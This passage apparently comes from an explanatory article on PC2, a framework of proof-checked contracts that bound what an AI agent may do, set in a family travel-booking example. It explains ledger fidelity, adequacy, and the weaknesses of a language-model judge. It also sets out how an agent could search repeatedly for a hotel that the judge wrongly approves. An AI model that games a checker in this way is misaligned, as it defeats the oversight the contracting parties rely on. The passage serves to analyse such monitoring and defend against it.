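So far the guarantee covers only the Airlock's records. To extend it to the family's actual money, Ciliberto and colleagues define a relation ρ(w, s), which means that the state s correctly describes the world w. They then add two conditions, both of which belong to premise 5:

- **Fidelity:** the description is correct when the contract starts, and every operation keeps it correct.
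- **Adequacy:** if ρ(w, s) and C(s) are true, then the world w is safe.

For the budget, each payment j has three amounts: the sum a_j that the payment provider has charged, the limit u_j that the provider has set for this payment, and the limit r_j in the Airlock's ledger. The ledger describes the world correctly if

a_j ≤ u_j ≤ r_j for every payment j.

For example, if the Aurora charges 870 euros against a limit of 900, the ledger counts 900. Adding up all the payments shows that the provider has charged no more than the ledger's total, which the clause keeps at or below 2,000 euros.

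To keep the ledger correct, the Airlock writes the entry before it contacts the provider and never deletes the entry. If it waited for a receipt, the ledger would briefly omit money the provider had already charged. This order also helps with the broken connections that could lead Soteria's agent to pay twice. The 900 euros stay in the ledger even if no answer arrives, and a second attempt uses the same identifier, so the provider treats it as the same payment.

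Engineers can prove that the Airlock's code follows this procedure, but they have to rely on the provider not to charge more than its limit. If the provider allowed itself an extra 2 per cent, the ledger would have to record 918 euros for the Aurora. Similarly, a digital signature can show that a booking service sent a confirmation, but the hotel may still cancel the room. PC2's designers therefore want the parties to list every such assumption, and who is responsible for it, before signing. A provider that breaks its promise may then owe compensation, but the family's money will still have been at risk.

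Adequacy can be proved once somebody has defined "safe", but that definition may leave something out. Ciliberto and colleagues mention a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates. The goal in their own travel contract requires a hotel for each night, but three hotels in three different cities would satisfy it.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that specification and modelling become the bottleneck as proofs get easier to produce. In one case they discuss, an engineer at Anthropic used a few short prompts to have a language model formalize the code of a toolkit for agents, mostly in Lean, and got 16 sets of bug fixes. They welcome this as a way to find bugs, but point out that it does not show whether the code is correct.

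### A language model as the appointed expert

No formula defines a good hotel, so the family and the agency agree on a specific language model and prompt to rate each hotel from photos and reviews. Under the contract, those ratings count as true.

The proof for the Aurora therefore shows that the expert gave the hotel at least a 7, and it would still be valid if the hotel were terrible and flattering photos had misled the expert. When a monitor uses a language model as a judge, the judge's mistakes undermine premise 2, because the check accepts outputs that violate the contract. In PC2 the check is exact, since the contract requires only a recorded rating, so the same mistakes undermine premise 5 instead. Adequacy is easy to prove if "safe" means that the expert approved every hotel, but if it means that every hotel is good, adequacy fails when the expert approves a bad one.

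Storing the first verdict prevents the agent from asking about the same hotel until it gets a better answer, but the agent can still search for a hotel that the expert misjudges. Suppose the expert has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly approving each bad hotel, independently of the others, and the agency has 50 bad partner hotels. The chance that at least one of them passes is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 per cent, and the agent can then book that one. An error rate measured on randomly chosen hotels would make the contract look much safer than it is.

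Ciliberto and colleagues recommend testing the expert on borderline and deliberately misleading cases, fixing what evidence it receives and limiting repeated attempts. They acknowledge that the record shows which procedure produced a verdict, not whether the verdict is accurate. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* describes a system with the same limitation. It uses protected hardware to certify that a particular safety filter ran before an agent replied. The certificate makes it possible to catch a company that falsely advertises a filter, but the filter may still have made the wrong decision.

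An appointed expert is still useful when two parties don't trust each other. Neither side can replace the expert after signing, and the agency cannot substitute its own opinion of the Belvedere. The family gets roughly what it would get from a human arbitrator, including the risk of a bad decision.

### What exists so far

PC2 comes with published definitions and theorems, Lean-checked proofs, and code for the Airlock. The session with the travel agent is an illustration with simplified proof scripts, not a record of an experiment. The paper covers one agent under one contract and leaves agents that share resources to a sequel.

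Nobody has measured how often agents find the proofs they need, how long the search takes or how many tasks they complete. Ciliberto and colleagues say that an evaluation should report completed tasks alongside violations and rejected calls, and test whether the contracts express what people want. They suggest that a language model could draft the clauses and look for outcomes that satisfy the clauses but would be unacceptable to the parties, such as a flight and a hotel on different dates.

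The closest available figures are Sun's from the Linux kernel, where 109 of 512 programs were still rejected even with a solver's help. Those proofs were about short stretches of code, but a proof about a tool call may also have to cover information the agent cannot see and everything an outside service might do.
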